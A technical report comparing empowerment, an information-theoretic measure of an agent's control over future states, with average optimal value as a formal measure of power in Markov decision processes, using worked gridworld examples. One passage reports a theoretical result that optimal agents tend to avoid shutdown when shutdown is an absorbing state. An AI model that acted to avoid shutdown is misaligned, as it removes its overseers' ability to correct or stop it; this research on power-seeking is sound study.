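# Empowerment as a Proxy for Reward and Power in Markov Decision Processes

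## Markov decision processes and what empowerment measures

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions influence the states it later reaches. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a substitute for objectives written by hand for each new system and task. Others have since used it to place simulated agents in mazes, to train assistants that help people without guessing what they want, and to rate agents built on language models. Computing empowerment doesn't require a reward function, so most of the theory concerns whether an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can use the agent's control over future states to judge how well it would do.

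Intuitively, an agent that can reach many states can probably reach the one that turns out to matter. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) hypothesized that empowerment gives an artificial agent a task-independent motivation that helps with a range of goals. They did not claim that the evidence had settled this, and they noted an exception. If the state someone wants the agent to reach offers few options, an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go there. A more precise claim requires a model of sequential choice and a measure of information.

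### States, policies and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s) for each state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

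The running example is a three-by-three grid. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends in the top right corner, and no reward in the other cells.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected total R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … from that state onward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the rewarding corner collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in the centre needs two moves to get there, so its value under the best policy is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. From the opposite corner, four moves away, the value is 6.56. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ gives 1, 0.81 and 0.656. On this scale, values stay between 0 and 1 whenever the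 rewards do.

Real agents do not always take the best action. A common model of this, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely but not certain. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β is its rationality coefficient. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal choice. For the agent in the centre of the grid, assuming for simplicity that it acts optimally from its second move on, up and right are worth 8.1 each, staying 7.29, and down and left 6.56 each. With β = 1, the agent goes up 35% of the time, right 35%, down 7% and left 7%, and stays 15% of the time.

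Dividing every reward by ten leaves the task the same, but with β = 1 the probabilities flatten to 22% for each of the two good moves, 20% for staying and 18% for each of the two bad ones. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. This matters when a formula contains β next to a reward that cannot exceed 1.

An MDP is ergodic under a fixed policy if the agent can always get from any state to any other and does not visit them in a fixed cycle. The starting state then stops mattering in the long run. If the agent in the grid picks among its five moves at random, its chance of being in any given cell tends to 1/9, wherever it starts. If the grid also has a pit with no way out, ergodicity fails because the agent eventually falls in and stays there.

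Some papers use a weaker condition under the same name. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) requires only that, under some pair of human and robot policies, every state has a positive probability of being reached from the starting state. Two rooms joined by a one-way door satisfy this condition if the agent starts in the first room, even though it can never return after passing through the door.

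### Information, capacity and what a second step loses

Entropy, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone looks at it. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for an agent that is equally likely to be in any of nine cells. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which another quantity removes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between two cells. It tries to go left or right with equal probability, and one time in ten it slips into the opposite cell. Without knowing the action, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the final cell. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the action provides 0.531 bits of information about the final cell.

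The figure depends on how often the agent chooses each action as well as on the floor. If the agent tries left nine times out of ten, it ends up on the left with probability 0.82. The uncertainty about the final cell is then only 0.680 bits before the action is known, and the action gives 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits of information about it. Information theorists describe the floor's effect separately as the channel, which is the set of conditional probabilities p(y | x). The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs could achieve. For the slippery corridor the capacity is 0.531 bits, which the agent attains by choosing left and right equally often.

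The data processing inequality states that if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). The step from Y to Z may lose information about X but cannot add any. For example, if the corridor agent has a sensor that misreports its cell one time in ten, the reading disagrees with the intended direction 18% of the time. The action then carries 0.320 bits of information about the reading, compared with 0.531 bits about the cell itself. The proof that links empowerment to reward uses this inequality at a central step. It also uses natural logarithms, which give information in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

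### Classical empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, put these pieces together. They were looking for a utility function that an organism or robot could use anywhere, without a designer adapting it to each task, and they noticed a family resemblance among things that animals and people pursue for no single purpose: status in a group of chimpanzees, money, mobility in board games such as Othello. Each of them lets its owner do many different things later on. Their proposal was to treat the agent's next n actions as a message, its sensor reading n steps later as the received signal, and the world in between as the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

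E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S at time t + n).

The original definition of empowerment is based on what the agent can sense. Work on MDPs generally uses the full state instead of the sensor reading, which cannot lower the value, by the data processing inequality. This report calls the quantity classical empowerment.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Salge and colleagues derive this from the fact that each action sequence leads to exactly one state. Knowing the sequence therefore leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by spreading its choices evenly over them.

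In the nine-cell grid, one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits in the centre, log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the middle of a side and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in a corner. In two steps, the agent can reach all nine cells from the centre (3.17 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits). In four steps, it can reach every cell from any starting point, so empowerment is 3.17 bits everywhere and no longer ranks the cells. The researcher chooses the horizon, and in a small world a long one can erase the differences in empowerment between states.

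Klyubin and colleagues did the same count on an infinite grid, where an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps: 5 cells in one step, 13 in two, 61 in five. They then added a box. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it falls from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent can push the box and perceive its position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same final position of the agent can now go with different positions of the box. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere. The formula contains nothing specific to boxes. In a ten-by-ten maze, they also found that ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a lower average distance from all other cells. This gives some support to the idea that empowered places are good starting points when the destination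 is unknown, but it is only one maze, and average distance matters only if the task is to reach a location.

Empowerment differs from a count of reachable states when the outcomes of actions are noisy. In the slippery corridor, two cells are reachable, so a count gives 1 bit, but the empowerment is 0.531 bits. If the agent slips half of the time, either action can still lead to both cells, but the choice of action has no effect on where the agent lands, so empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues made the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions, all with the same perceived result. Empowerment also drops to zero once a predator has eaten the agent, because all actions then have the same effect, even though the measure contains no term for survival.

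Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its state. Suppose a lever moves a platform up in half of all worlds and down in the other half. An agent that knows which kind of world it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If we average the two worlds before computing the channel, the lever's effect appears random and empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues state the general result that averaging first never yields more empowerment than computing it in each state and then averaging. Papers on MDPs assume that the state is known and use the state-by-state version.

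Later authors have disagreed more about what counts as the input to the channel than about any other choice in the definition. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) lists three answers from earlier work: the next action alone, a sequence of actions, and the label of a whole policy that reacts to what happens along the way. The 2005 definition uses an open-loop sequence, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without observing the results. Philippe Capdepuy later allowed feedback, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) builds on his version, which replaces mutual information with directed information, a variant for settings where agent and environment influence each other. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but they also cite an example of Capdepuy's in which it raised empowerment.

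Measuring information one action at a time can give a different result from measuring it over a whole sequence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example in which an agent presses 0 or 1 twice. The screen shows 0 until the end, when it shows 0 if the two presses were equal and 1 if they differed. If the presses are random, neither one alone carries information about the next screen, so the one-step terms add up to 0 bits, but the pair determines the final screen and carries 1 bit. This example uses what the agent observes. A proper MDP would require the state to record the first press. Each press would then carry 1 bit about the next state, so the one-step terms would add up to 2 bits, while the pair would still carry only 1 bit about the final screen. The sum of one-step terms can therefore be smaller or larger than the information in the whole sequence,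 so inferring one from the other requires justification.

### How the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum

In stochastic environments, the maximum over action distributions rarely has a simple formula. Researchers usually find it with an iterative procedure that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. The procedure starts from a uniform distribution over the actions. In each round, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each action's outcome distribution from that of the current mixture of actions. This divergence measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution lies from another. The procedure then multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability from actions whose outcomes resemble the mixture's to actions with more distinctive outcomes.

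Suppose an agent has three actions: left and right, which always work, and a jump that lands it on either side with equal probability. Choosing uniformly among them gives 0.667 bits of information. The outcome distributions for left and right each diverge from the mixture by 1 bit, and the jump's diverges by 0, so the first round doubles the weights of left and right and leaves the jump's unchanged. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.8 bits of information. The next two rounds give 0.889 and 0.941 bits. The procedure converges on 1 bit as the jump's probability approaches 0.

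The problem is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the calculation is still computationally demanding. Each state can be handled independently of the others, but the number of action sequences is the number of actions raised to the power n. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. This growth is one reason exact values of classical empowerment come mostly from small grids and puzzles.

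The algorithm also suggests a geometric interpretation of empowerment, which Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* for discounted MDPs with reactive policies. From a given state, each policy produces a distribution over future states. Classical empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of these distributions, with distance measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the slippery corridor, the centre of the ball is the even split between the two cells, and the outcomes of "left" and "right" each lie 0.531 bits from it. A state has high empowerment when the futures available from it are far apart. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a key opens additional regions, and an agent that seeks high-empowerment states fetches the key first and then goes to the middle of the room, which is not the physical centre of the map.

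### Effective empowerment

Classical empowerment describes what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues state that the action distribution that attains the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment and differs from how an empowerment-seeking agent behaves. Effective empowerment drops the maximization and is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows. The corridor agent that tries left nine times in ten has a classical empowerment of 0.531 bits and an effective empowerment of 0.211 bits. If it always tries left, its effective empowerment is zero, no matter how reliably its moves succeed.

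Ji and colleagues call the two quantities "potential" and "effective" empowerment and trace the distinction to Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis. They illustrate it with a hiker on a mountain. Potential empowerment is highest at the peak, where many trails lead down, so an agent that seeks it climbs to the peak and stays there. A hiker who is descending by one trail or another has effective empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, potential empowerment rates a state, and effective empowerment rates a set of policies from that state.

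Effective empowerment and capacity are easy to confuse. Myers and colleagues, for example, present mutual information in general as the distance from the average future to the furthest achievable one. That is correct for the action distribution that attains the capacity, but not for other policies. When the corridor agent chooses left nine times in ten, the outcomes of "right" lie 1.79 bits from the average, while the mutual information is 0.211 bits. Effective empowerment is defined for the agent's actual policy, so it equals this distance only when that policy attains the capacity.

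Effective empowerment can give an optimal agent a score of zero, which makes it an odd measure of competence. If the agent starts in the centre of the nine-cell grid and follows a fixed route to a goal that is always the top right corner, it always goes up first. Its first action has no uncertainty, so it can carry no information. The measure makes more sense when the goal varies and the observer does not know it. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the nine cells, and the agent chooses at random between equally short routes. To the observer, the agent then stays with probability 1/9 and moves in each direction with probability 2/9, so the first action carries 2.28 bits about the next cell, close to the capacity of 2.32. The analysis by Myers and colleagues also uses a random reward function. Over longer horizons, part of the information an action carries about the future therefore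 comes from what it reveals about the goal that the agent's later actions will serve, in addition to what the action itself causes.

Three forms of effective empowerment are in current use, and they are different quantities.

Myers and colleagues take a single action and a future state at a random distance. The number of steps K follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1 − γ, so that with γ = 0.9 the future state lies about ten steps ahead on average. They compute the information that the current action carries about this state, and add the results over the whole run with discounting:

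E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

The formula above conditions only on the current state, but the paper's analysis connecting empowerment to reward uses the full history of states and past actions. In practice, the paper estimates empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real future states from random ones.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, keep the single action and the random distance but replace the discounted sum with an average over the states the agent visits.

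In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use the mutual information between a sequence of H actions and the state exactly H steps later, I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s), and take the discounted sum of these values along the run. They describe this as the quantity used in earlier work, including the 2024 paper by Myers and colleagues. However, that paper uses one action and a random horizon, so the 2025 quantity is closer to the 2005 definition without the maximum.

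| | Actions | Future state | Combined over time by | Upper limit in the nine-cell grid, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | one | random distance ahead | discounted sum | 23.2 bits |
| Song and colleagues | one | random distance ahead | average over visited states | 2.32 bits |
| Yang and colleagues | sequence of H | exactly H steps ahead | discounted sum | 31.7 bits |

The limits in the last column depend only on the number of actions and cells. They are log₂ 5 for a single action and log₂ 9 for a long sequence, multiplied by ten for a sum. No agent in the grid would reach all of them.

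The sequence form has a weakness that the single-action form avoids when the goal is fixed. Suppose the wind blows an agent to the left or right bank of a river at random, and the agent then presses a button labeled with that bank's name. The button does nothing, but the agent's two actions together still carry 1 bit about where it ends up, because the second was a reaction to the wind. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that mutual information is symmetric and so cannot distinguish cause from effect, and that capacity avoids the problem because it assumes complete control over the input. Effective empowerment drops that assumption, so for agents that react to a noisy world, a high H-step value may include some information that flowed from the world to the actions.

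### Why a sum and an average cannot share one bound

The difference between a discounted sum and an average matters when the result is compared with a reward. If each of an agent's actions carries half a bit of information about the future, its average effective empowerment is 0.5 bits whatever the discount factor. Its discounted sum is 5 bits at γ = 0.9, 50 bits at γ = 0.99 and 500 bits at γ = 0.999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

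Myers and colleagues compare the sum with goal-averaged reward, this report's term for the expected discounted reward of the agent's actual policy, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They state that this reward lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem says that for γ close enough to 1, the square root of the summed empowerment is at most a constant times this reward. Because the reward cannot exceed 1, the summed empowerment must stay below a fixed bound, even at long horizons. This requires the information in each action to shrink at least as fast as 1 − γ on average, which would mean that agents covered by the theorem have almost no influence per action. The other possibility is that the sum needs a factor of 1 − γ in front of it, which would make it an average with weights that decline over time.

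Because 1 − γ is smaller than 1, any ceiling that held for the sum would also hold for the weighted average, but a ceiling on the average constrains the sum very little. Song and colleagues measure an average and cite the bound in support of it without showing a conversion. Their average also covers the states in the agent's recorded trajectories, which need not have the declining weights. The number in their experiments therefore differs from the number in the theorem by a factor that depends on the horizon, so one cannot get a guaranteed reward by putting the measured value into the formula.

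The word "average" causes a second confusion. In the theory of MDPs, "average reward" normally means the long-run reward per time step: run one policy on one reward function for a very long time, and divide the total by the number of steps. Goal-averaged reward averages over goals, and it keeps the discounting. (When the agent is optimal for each goal it becomes the average optimal value, which Alexander Turner and colleagues use as a formal measure of power.)

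If the goal in the nine-cell grid is a random cell that gives a reward of 1 per step, an optimal agent eventually stays on the goal and receives 1 per step, wherever it started. The goal-averaged reward, with γ = 0.9 and the scaling that keeps it below 1, does depend on the starting cell: 0.871 from the centre, 0.843 from the middle of a side and 0.816 from a corner. One-step empowerment puts the cells in the same order, at 2.32, 2 and 1.58 bits. This is the hoped-for connection between empowerment and reward, but the grid favours this connection because moves are reliable and goals are spread evenly over the cells. If the goal were always in one corner, that corner would be the best place to start and would still have the lowest empowerment.

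When γ rises to 0.99, the gap between centre and corner shrinks from 0.055 to less than 0.007. As γ approaches 1, the scaled discounted reward converges to the long-run reward per step, which in an ergodic MDP does not depend on the starting state. The theorem's guarantee applies when γ is near 1, where being in an empowered cell gives almost no advantage.

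## Power as average optimal value, and where empowerment departs from it

On the nine-cell grid, one-step empowerment ranks the cells in the same order as the expected reward of an optimal agent with a random goal. Researchers have also studied this expected reward as a definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s) for a reward function R is the value of state s under the best policy for R, so it measures how well an agent starting from s could achieve the goal that R describes. Averaging V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions gives the state's average optimal value.

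### The definition and its normalization

The raw average has two faults as a measure of control. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Take an absorbing state, meaning one that no action leaves, with a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent has nothing to decide. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current reward and rescale the rest:

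POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation runs over reward functions. The absorbing state now scores 0.5 at every discount factor, which is simply its expected reward. In the nine-cell grid, with a random goal cell and γ = 0.9, the centre scores 0.956, the middle of a side 0.924 and a corner 0.894. From here on, "average optimal value" means this normalized quantity. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their scores differ by at most 1 − γ, so a long horizon flattens the differences between neighbouring cells.

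The paper's theorems concern what is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" refers to a count of the ways to reassign any given reward function's rewards to the states. At some forks, the futures open to the agent after action A contain a copy of those open after action B, with other states in the same pattern. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions on the fork, at least as many reassignments make A optimal and B not as do the opposite. The same holds for which action leads to more power. At γ = 1, only long-run behaviour matters, and the condition becomes easier to meet. One corollary is that optimal agents tend not to end up in any given absorbing state if they could settle elsewhere, so where shutdown is an absorbing state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, and Turner and colleagues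 caution that they do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### The case against empowerment

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that average optimal value suits MDPs better than classical empowerment does. One of their objections is that classical empowerment requires choosing a horizon n, and this choice ignores the agent's discount factor γ. The choice can matter a lot, since four-step empowerment is equal in all nine cells of the grid. A defender of empowerment can answer that γ must be chosen too, since an observer who doesn't know an agent's rewards will seldom know how the agent discounts them. A defender can also avoid choosing n by using the versions of empowerment from Myers and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, which draw the future state at a random distance that γ controls.

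The choice of n matters even when n is large, because empowerment may not converge as n grows. Suppose an agent in a hallway can step into a left room or a right room, and both rooms lead only back to the hallway. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be in the hallway, so empowerment is zero. The appendix gives a small graph whose empowerment also depends on whether n is even. Average optimal value does converge as γ approaches 1. In the hallway, with independent uniform rewards, it is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which tends to 0.583.

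Observing the state at a random distance fixes this problem. Suppose the agent commits to one of two policies, always left or always right. The observed state reveals the policy only if it is a room, not the hallway. The capacity from policies to future states is then 1 / (1 + γ) bits, which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and tends smoothly to 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

A harder objection is that classical empowerment measures influence over the state at only one future time, while an agent may care about what happens on the way. Suppose a person takes one of two jobs and then settles permanently in one of two cities. In the rigid world, each job leads to a different city, while in the flexible world, either job leaves both cities open. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds after any number of steps from one upward. But a person in the flexible world can pick the better job and the better city independently,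 so with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, average optimal value is 0.667 there and 0.651 in the rigid world.

The random distance does not help here, because a single future state shows either the job or the city but never both, so the capacity stays at 1 bit in both worlds. Counting whole trajectories works, because the rigid world has two (1 bit) and the flexible world has four (2 bits). Turner and colleagues suggest an adjustment of this kind, using the capacity between actions and the trajectories that stationary policies produce. They still prefer optimal value, with good reason. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. Alternating adds a trajectory to the count, but it adds nothing to average optimal value, because no reward function makes alternating strictly better than staying in the better of the two states.

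At γ = 0.5 the flexible world scores higher (0.667 to 0.617), but the difference disappears as γ approaches 1, because the permanent city then outweighs the temporary job. So the objection is sound and matters most for agents with short horizons.

Empowerment still has the advantage of needing no distribution over rewards. Average optimal value needs one, and the choice of distribution can determine the result. As Turner and colleagues point out, a distribution that always rewards a dead end gives that dead end the highest possible power. They avoid this problem in their theorems by counting reassignments of rewards, which amounts to treating no state as special.

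### Choosing among n absorbing states

The two measures can agree closely, as when n actions from one state lead with certainty to n different absorbing states. Empowerment is then log₂ n. Average optimal value is the expected reward of the best of the n states, since an optimal agent goes there and stays. This expression for average optimal value holds at every γ with the normalization above, and in the limit as γ approaches 1 if the raw value is only multiplied by 1 − γ.

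If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the largest of n rewards has an expected value of n / (n + 1). The papers that link empowerment to reward instead assume that the rewards of all N states in the MDP are drawn uniformly from the simplex, meaning they are nonnegative and sum to 1. One way to draw such rewards is to take N independent exponential variables with mean 1 and divide each by their total. The smallest of n such variables averages 1/n, the next is larger by 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on up to the largest, whose mean is H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The total has mean N and is independent of the normalized rewards, so the expected largest reward among n states is H_n / N.

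| Options n | Empowerment (bits) | Average optimal value, independent uniform rewards | Average optimal value, simplex rewards, N = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.231 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.889 | 0.302 |

All three columns rank the states in the same order, but how average optimal value grows with empowerment depends on the reward distribution. Each doubling of n adds 1 bit of empowerment. With independent uniform rewards, successive doublings add 0.167, 0.133 and 0.089 to the value, and these gains shrink because no reward can exceed 1. With simplex rewards, they add 0.056, 0.065 and 0.070, approaching 0.077. H_n grows like a logarithm, so with simplex rewards value is close to a linear function of empowerment.

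The comparison requires a fixed N. If each world contained only the starting state and its n outcomes, N would be n + 1, and the simplex values for 1, 2, 4 and 8 options would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.417 and 0.302. Beyond two options, the value would fall as options were added, because the same total reward is spread over more states. Simplex rewards are therefore suitable for comparing states within one MDP, but not MDPs of different sizes.

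### Noise can reverse the ranking

The next example includes unreliable actions. One state offers two options that always work. Its empowerment is 1 bit, and its average optimal value with independent uniform rewards is 0.667. Another state offers eight options, each of which leads to its own target with probability 0.6 and otherwise to one of the other seven targets, chosen uniformly at random.

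By symmetry, the agent reaches capacity when it uses all eight options equally often. The uncertainty about the outcome is then 3 bits. Once we know which option the agent chose, 0.971 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it hit its target, plus 0.4 × log₂ 7 = 1.123 bits about where it landed if it missed. Empowerment is 3 − 2.094 = 0.906 bits, less than for the two reliable options.

To maximize value, the agent aims at the best of the eight states, whose expected reward is 0.889. The eight rewards sum to 4 on average, so the other seven average 0.444 each. Aiming at the best state therefore yields 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.444 = 0.711, more than the two reliable options give. The state with eight unreliable options now has the higher average optimal value but the lower empowerment. The gap in value is wider with simplex rewards, at 1.93/N for the eight unreliable options and 1.5/N for the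 two reliable ones.

This happens because expected reward and mutual information respond differently to a miss. Expected reward falls linearly with reliability, and a miss still lands the agent somewhere worth half as much as the best state. Mutual information falls as it becomes less certain where the agent will land, and even a small chance of a miss raises that uncertainty steeply. Cutting reliability from 1 to 0.6 therefore leaves 80% of the value but only 30% of the capacity. At a reliability of 0.5, the eight options have the same value as the two reliable ones, but their empowerment is 0.596 bits, compared with 1 bit for the reliable pair. The eight options don't reach 1 bit until reliability is about 0.63, so the two rankings conflict between 0.5 and 0.63.

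Capacity also depends on where the misses go. If every miss leads to a ninth state that no option targets, the failure rate is still 40%, but a miss can no longer be mistaken for a hit on another target. Capacity then doubles to 1.8 bits, while the value rises only from 0.711 to 0.733. Confusion between actions therefore accounts for 0.89 of the 2.09 bits that the eight options lost to noise. This confusion makes it harder to infer which action was taken, but it has much less effect on the reward collected.

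Noise that doesn't obscure which action the agent took has the opposite effect. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two sure outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If each coin has its own pair of outcomes, the outcome always reveals which coin the agent picked, so the capacity is 1 bit in both cases. Average optimal value is 0.667 for the sure outcomes but 0.617 for the tosses, because the agent can pick only the pair with the better average, not the best of the four outcomes.

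A defender of empowerment can reply that this apparent failure depends on how the states are described. Adding the weather to the description of each state splits each of the two sure outcomes at random into a rainy and a dry version, which is formally the same as the two coin tosses. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, but average optimal value falls to 0.617, because independent rewards treat the weather as something the agent might care about as much as everything else. The fall is right if the agent does care about the weather, but otherwise it happens only because the researcher described the world in more detail. Anyone who uses average optimal value therefore has to decide which differences between states could matter, and choosing independent rewards already makes that decision, even though the choice is supposed to be neutral.

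### What a count of options leaves out

When nobody knows which options are good, average optimal value and empowerment both increase with the number of options. But often somebody does know, and a single good option can then be better than many uncertain ones. For example, a certain reward of 0.95 is better than a free choice among eight options with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, where the best reward averages 0.889. Yet empowerment is 0 bits for the single option and 3 bits for the eight. Average optimal value can account for such knowledge if the reward distribution includes it, but the formula for empowerment cannot. The only defense is that empowerment was meant for observers without this knowledge, which is fair but limits where the measure applies.

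People also give up options to get what they want. In the example with n absorbing states, an optimal agent moves to the best one and has zero empowerment from then on. Its average optimal value also drops to 0.5, even though it is now collecting the highest reward available. Anyone using either number to measure success would conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

The same tension can arise before the agent reaches its goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state from which three end states are still reachable, while going northeast is a more direct route to two of the three. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the northern state has an average optimal value of 0.75 and the northeastern one 0.667. But north is the optimal move for only a third of reward functions, because for the other two thirds it is a detour. The average favours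 north because an agent that goes northeast loses a lot when the third end state is the best one, while an agent that goes north loses only a little time otherwise. So even when power is defined as the ability to achieve goals, the move that increases it is usually suboptimal in this environment.

Average optimal value also counts options that an agent could not realistically find. Under some policy a person would buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they therefore have the power to win the lottery. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. In one state, half of them lead to one absorbing state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third absorbing state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent does better in the second state (0.75 against 0.667 with uniform rewards). An agent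 that learns by trial and error will never find the two rare actions, so it does better in the first (0.667 against 0.5).

To fix this, they replace the optimal policy with the best policy that the agent knows for each reward function, which gives goal-averaged reward in their normalization. Classical empowerment has the same flaw as the optimal measure. It gives the second state 1.58 bits and the first 1 bit, because it maximizes over action distributions, including those that single out the rare actions. Effective empowerment avoids this flaw, since an agent that picks actions at random has 1 bit in the first state and practically none in the second.

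### Heitzig and Potham's goal-based metric

Heitzig and Potham have proposed a measure that starts from goals and from how people actually choose. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give its current form. They want an AI system to preserve human power without having to guess what any particular human wants, and they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. In their framework a goal is a set of states. For each goal g, a model of human behaviour gives C(g), the discounted probability that the person reaches it. The person's power in bits is

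I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

summed over all possible goals, with ζ greater than 1.

The measure's form follows largely from a list of axioms. One requires that adding an unreachable goal leaves power unchanged. Another makes power additive across independent situations, which produces the logarithm. The exponent ζ comes from a preference for reliability, which requires power to increase when some probability of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power, the same as under classical empowerment. At ζ = 2, the choice between two coin tosses gives 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the choice between two sure outcomes.

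Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that I is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, each goal is one outcome, and ζ = 1. Their proof fits the geometric picture in which empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball containing the available outcome distributions. Let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. Dividing these highest probabilities by Z gives a distribution that can serve as the centre of a ball. Every action's outcome distribution lies within log₂ Z bits of this centre, so the smallest ball has a radius of at most log₂ Z, which equals I.

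For k equally likely single-outcome goals, Z / k is the average probability of success. By the inequality, this average is at least 2^E / k, where E is the empowerment in bits. For the eight unreliable options, the bound is 0.23 and the actual average is 0.6. Because the bound is loose, the rankings can reverse without violating it. For decisions over several steps, similar inequalities are only a conjecture.

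When ζ is larger than 1, the measure is an upper bound on a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty left once the action is known. The 2025 paper states that maximizing this version is a non-convex problem and therefore harder. This is wrong for a single choice, because mutual information is concave in the action probabilities and the subtracted term is linear in them, so every local maximum is a global one. The 2026 paper says only that the maximizing distribution is typically harder to find.

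The exponent ζ also determines whether the measure agrees with average optimal value or with empowerment in the noisy reversal. For a rational person and negligible discounting, the eight unreliable options give log₂(8 × 0.6^ζ) bits, and the two reliable options give 1 bit. At ζ = 2 the unreliable options give 1.53 bits and rank higher, as they do under average optimal value. Above ζ ≈ 2.7 they give less than 1 bit and rank lower, as they do under empowerment. Choosing ζ therefore requires a judgment about how much reliability is worth.

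The larger difference from empowerment is in how power treats fallible people. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses from a menu of k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the desired option has value 1 and the others 0. The person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Longer menus make mistakes more likely, and Heitzig and Potham show that power peaks at about k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), or about six options when β = 2 and ζ = 2. With these values, their formula for power gives 0.63 bits for two options, 1.09 for six and −0.22 for fifty. Empowerment over the same menus rises from 1 to 2.58 to 5.64 bits, so an assistant that maximized it would keep adding options.

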